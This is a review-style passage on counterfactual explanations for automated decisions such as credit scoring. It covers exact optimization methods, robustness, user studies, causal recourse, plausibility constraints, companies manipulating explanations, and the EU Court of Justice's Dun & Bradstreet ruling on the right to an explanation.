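Papantonis and Belle (2024), in *Principled diverse counterfactuals in multilinear models*, extended Russell's integer-programming method to models it could not handle before, namely decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and Bayesian-network classifiers. Each path through a decision tree is a series of yes/no conditions. To block a path with four conditions, the integer program requires that at most three of them hold, which is a linear constraint. Blocking every path that ends in refusal leaves only records that the tree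 approves.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle for tree models of moderate size. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, used mixed integer programs to find provably nearest counterfactuals within seconds. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared that method with constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out impossible values. For one type of random forest with 100 trees, the median times on ten data sets ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds with constraint programming and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds with the integer program. Much of the gap came from setting up the problem, and the two methods took about the same time to solve it.

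Neural networks are harder. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues worked with networks in which each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. One yes/no variable per unit records which of these happens, and everything else is linear. On networks with two layers of ten units, their method was faster than DiCE and found closer counterfactuals. On larger networks, it slowed down more than DiCE did and sometimes failed to find a counterfactual because of numerical errors.

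Mohammadi and colleagues also criticized Russell's rules for requiring only that each new answer differ from the earlier ones. The rules do more than that, since they ban whole changes, but they set no minimum distance between answers, so Mohammadi and colleagues added one.

### Small changes to the applicant or the model

Exact methods can still give similar people very different answers. In the invented example, an applicant who missed a payment four months ago is closer to approval through a spotless history (a distance of 1.20) than through reaching 30 months since the missed payment (1.30). If the payment was missed six months ago, the two distances swap, and reaching 30 months is closer. These almost identical applicants would get different advice if each saw only the first answer, but Russell's full list contains both answers for both applicants.

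Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, showed that this problem is unavoidable for some models if a method returns only one counterfactual. Returning every counterfactual that is almost as near as the best one would largely solve it, but there may be infinitely many. They therefore select a small, diverse set, and their method was more robust than DiCE in their experiments.

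Retraining the model can also invalidate counterfactuals. Leofante and Potyka cite several studies in which slight changes to a neural network's weights did this to counterfactuals from many existing methods. The nearest answers are especially vulnerable because they often lie exactly on the threshold. If the invented lender changed the constant in its formula from −20 to −21, both of the original applicant's answers would fail by one point. Requiring a score of 5 instead of 0 would protect against that change, but the distance to the nearest answer would then rise from 1.15 to 1.60.

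## Do counterfactuals help the people who receive them?

Mittelstadt and colleagues and Russell both gave advice to people who build explanation tools. Between them, they ask designers to:

- state the range over which an approximation holds, and why they chose that range;
- answer the contrast the person cares about;
- show a few short alternatives first, with some way to explore the rest;
- allow follow-up questions, including questions about whether the decision was justified;
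- keep records that let people contest a decision and let auditors trace errors afterwards.

Russell described two ways to contest a credit decision with a counterfactual. First, the applicant can dispute incorrect data. For example, the counterfactual might change an entry that puts the last missed payment 15 months ago, when the applicant has paid on time for longer than that. Second, the applicant can show that the model breaks a rule FICO set for its data, that a more recent missed payment must never improve the result. A counterfactual in which the applicant would have qualified with a missed payment 7 months ago instead of 15 would prove this. Russell's own classifier passed this test.

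Mittelstadt and colleagues also warned that whoever chooses the explanation can steer the person who receives it. A company may want to build trust, while the applicant wants to know what went wrong. A dishonest company could discourage a challenge by picking an explanation that makes the decision look reasonable, such as one that cites a postcode standing in for a legally protected characteristic. Mittelstadt and colleagues hoped that dialogue would reduce this risk.

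### Tests with users

Researchers have tested few counterfactual methods on people. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey of more than 100 methods, which found that only 21% had been tested with users.

*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing several counterfactuals helps people or overwhelms them. The participants had no special knowledge of machine learning or the subject. Those who saw several counterfactuals understood more and were more satisfied than those who saw one. The study also included features for comparing the counterfactuals, and participants' written answers suggested that these features may have improved understanding.

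Upadhyay and colleagues compared counterfactuals with reason codes, the short ranked lists of important factors that lenders already use in credit scoring. Participants played career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and earned a bonus for getting the student accepted quickly. The algorithm that produced the explanations did not take the timetable into account. The courses in the counterfactual fitted into two semesters in half of the tasks, but took three in the rest, where another combination would have worked in two.

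The analysis covered 100 participants, each of whom used both kinds of explanation.

| Outcome | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, timetable suits the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, timetable does not suit it | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance. About a fifth of the plans made with counterfactuals failed, even though copying the counterfactual on the screen would have worked every time. The difference in the last row was large. Successful plans took either two or three semesters, and only about one in ten took two with counterfactuals, compared with about half with reason codes. Most participants shown counterfactuals had followed the courses listed in them, while those given reason codes knew which skills counted most and could trade one against another.

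Yet 74% of participants said they preferred the counterfactuals. That fits Miller's finding that people like contrastive explanations, but here the preference was a poor guide to which explanation worked better. Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetables on purpose, so their experiment shows that hidden circumstances can matter, but not how often they do. The participants were also planning for fictional students and had only the bonus at stake.

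In a follow-up with 102 participants, Upadhyay and colleagues offered two counterfactuals at once. Acceptance rose above the level for reason codes, but plans still took longer when the timetable was awkward. The team recommended that researchers who continue to use counterfactuals focus on giving several, which supports Russell's approach.

Lenders have a reason to resist longer lists, because each extra answer reveals more of the scoring rule. The invented lender in the previous section would approve an applicant with two inquiries after 30 months without a missed payment, or with one inquiry after 25. Anyone who sees both answers can work out that the extra inquiry adds five months to the wait. This helps the applicant, but a competitor with enough such answers could reconstruct the formula. In response to the related worry about applicants gaming the system, Russell said that lenders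 should build more accurate models, so that people who improve their scores also become less likely to default.

### Points and ranges

People are apt to infer more from a single counterfactual than it establishes. Someone who hears that an income of $45,000 would have secured the loan will assume that $50,000 would too. That assumption is safe for an ordinary numerical variable in a linear score like Russell's, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that it can be false for a complex model. The paper proposes cards that would accompany a counterfactual and address such inferences. This extends to counterfactuals the demand that Mittelstadt and colleagues made of approximations. Bove (2023) similarly argues in a doctoral thesis that people can draw wrong conclusions even from consistent explanations.

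Another remedy is to give a range for each variable instead of one value. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 236 people who estimated house prices with help from a model. Each person received single-point counterfactuals, counterfactuals with ranges, feature importance scores, or no explanation.

People who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those with no explanation. The improvement for people who saw single points fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). But the estimated reductions in error were close, at 0.164 for ranges and 0.123 for points on the study's scale, and the explanation types did not differ significantly when compared directly. Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior is therefore too strong. None of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's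 output for a new house.

Ranges also made people more willing to let the model decide, although this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Deferring to the model was sensible here, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier study in which contrastive rules made users feel they understood a system better but did not help them predict its behaviour, and users tended to follow its advice even when it was incorrect. However, Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians and laypeople relied less on wrong AI assessments when they saw counterfactuals than feature-based explanations.

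Results vary this much partly because the studies measure different things. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reviews studies in which comprehension rose but satisfaction did not, and others that found the reverse. In one study it describes, satisfaction depended heavily on whether the explanation matched people's sense of fairness and whether they thought they could act on it. Familiarity with the subject and the type of variable also affect results, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) suggests such factors may have more influence than the counterfactuals themselves.

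### A change in the data is not an action

The timetable experiment grew out of an objection that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raised in 2020. A counterfactual changes entries in a file, but the file may not show what an applicant would have to do to make those changes in real life. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a parent who learns that another $10,000 of income would secure a loan. The parent may be unable to work extra shifts because of childcare but could easily use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card, and the data alone can't show which change is harder.

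Acting on a counterfactual can also change other factors in the decision. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves scores of 60 or more. Someone who earns $40,000 and has held their job for eight years scores 56, so the counterfactual is that they would have been approved with an income of $44,000. But if they get that salary by changing jobs, their years in the job fall to zero and their score drops to 44. The new job would have to pay $60,000 for them to be approved.

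A method that took this into account would search through actions instead of altered records. For each action, it would use a causal model to predict the whole resulting record, then run the classifier on that record. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) concludes that recommendations of this kind require causal knowledge. It also notes that existing methods assume that the workings of the world are known and stay the same, that nothing changes except through the applicant's own actions, and that the classifier stays the same. The last assumption is false when a lender retrains its model every few months.

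The 2017 paper's defence, that this would ask too much of companies, is more convincing for people correcting an error than for people planning another application. For planning, asking applicants what they can change is easier than building a causal model. Upadhyay and colleagues describe GAM Coach, a tool that lets people say which variables they can change, by how much and with what difficulty, and then searches again. Its users preferred the personalized plans to the default ones. This comes close to the follow-up questions that Mittelstadt and colleagues wanted, but the tool still treats variables as independent, and its evaluation mainly measured users' opinions.

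### Implausible people

The nearest approved record may describe an implausible person, like the applicant in Russell's test whose oldest account would have been nearly 67 years old. Němeček and colleagues addressed this with LiCE, a method that uses Russell's mixed polytope but also requires the record to be reasonably likely.

LiCE estimates likelihood with a sum-product network. The network starts with a simple distribution for each variable, multiplies these to get the probability of a combination of values, and takes weighted averages over different groups of records. A record scores well if its values commonly occur together. To put this into a mixed integer program, Němeček and colleagues work with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. The logarithm of a sum isn't linear, so LiCE approximates each average by keeping only the largest term. This understates the logarithm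 by at most log n at each averaging step, where n is the number of terms. In their tests, the average error for the whole network was between 0.09 and 0.53, small compared with the differences between methods.

They tested LiCE on neural networks with 500 records from each of three data sets. The strict version required every counterfactual to be at least as likely as the median training record. The table compares this version with the same program without a likelihood requirement, which generated up to ten counterfactuals and then picked the likeliest.

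| Data set | Average distance, without → with | Variables changed | Records with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 5.9 → 11.0 | 2.1 → 4.4 | 100% → 60.0% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 5.8 → 9.7 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 100% → 90.6% |
| German Credit | 4.4 → 4.4 | 2.3 → 2.1 | 99.4% → 99.4% |

Requiring plausibility therefore had almost no downside on German Credit. It nearly doubled the distance on Give Me Some Credit, where the solver failed to find an answer within two minutes for 40% of the records. A milder version, which rewarded likelihood without requiring it, kept the distances short and nearly always found an answer. It made the counterfactuals much more likely on German Credit, slightly more likely on Give Me Some Credit, and no more likely on Adult.

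It isn't clear how much plausibility people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which users gave poor ratings to counterfactuals chosen for closeness and few changed variables, calling them unrealistic or undesirable. But Němeček and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which users preferred closeness to plausibility. A particular applicant may also be unable to achieve a plausible counterfactual, so LiCE has separate constraints for variables that cannot change or can only increase.

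Those constraints suit someone planning another application, but they can hide evidence of discrimination. In Russell's law-school test, the most revealing counterfactual changed a student's race. A tool that never alters race or sex would not have produced it. A company would need to run the search once with the constraints to give advice and again without them to check for bias.

### Explanations that mislead on purpose

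*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives an example of the steering that Mittelstadt and colleagues feared. A bank tells a woman that she would have received a loan if her income had been above $3,000, she had spent ten more years in her job and she had asked for $100,000 less. It doesn't tell her that she would also have received the loan if she were a man. The bank's explanation is true, but it would not lead her to suspect discrimination.

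*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) showed that a company can also build the deception into the model. Many methods start at the applicant's record and move step by step towards approval, so a small change in the starting point can produce a very different answer. A company can train its model to exploit this. An auditor who runs the usual search finds that two groups must make similarly difficult changes to be approved. But when the favoured group's records are slightly altered, the same search finds much easier changes for them.

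Exact methods such as Russell's offer some protection. If the distance measure stays fixed, slightly altering a record changes its distance to the nearest approved record by no more than the size of the alteration. The recommended change may still switch from one variable to another, as the previous section showed, but it cannot suddenly become much easier. These methods don't prevent a bank from computing counterfactuals correctly and showing only the convenient ones. To catch that, someone outside the bank would have to run the search or at least see the full list, so the records that Mittelstadt and colleagues asked for would have to include enough information to repeat the search.

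### The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took up these questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, the information she received indicated that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the dispute over what it had to disclose was referred to the Court of Justice.

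The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision was made and of its result (paragraph 57). It based the right on Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and used Recital 71 to interpret it. The 2017 paper had found no such binding right. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand why it was made. Both 2019 papers also emphasize contesting decisions.

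An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to hand over its mathematical formula, among other things. The Court answered that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). For a credit profile like CK's, the Court said a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62), which is the information a counterfactual gives.

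But the judgment doesn't oblige companies to use counterfactuals. Paragraph 62 describes one way to satisfy the law and leaves the decision to the national court. The Court did not say how many alternatives a person should see, how to measure distance or whether the changes must be achievable. Companies also don't have to disclose the full algorithm. To check whether the data are accurate, a person has to rely on the separate right to see them (paragraph 63).

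Trade secrets can still limit what the person learns. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides (paragraphs 74 to 76). Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. The explanation must also describe the procedure the company "actually applied", so Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the favourable result it gave CK and the result that led to the refusal.

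The Oxford Internet Institute says that Google, Vodafone, IBM and Accenture implemented counterfactuals in products without waiting for the Court, but it doesn't name the products or say who uses them. A tool that helps engineers inspect a model would count as an implementation even if no rejected applicant ever saw a counterfactual.
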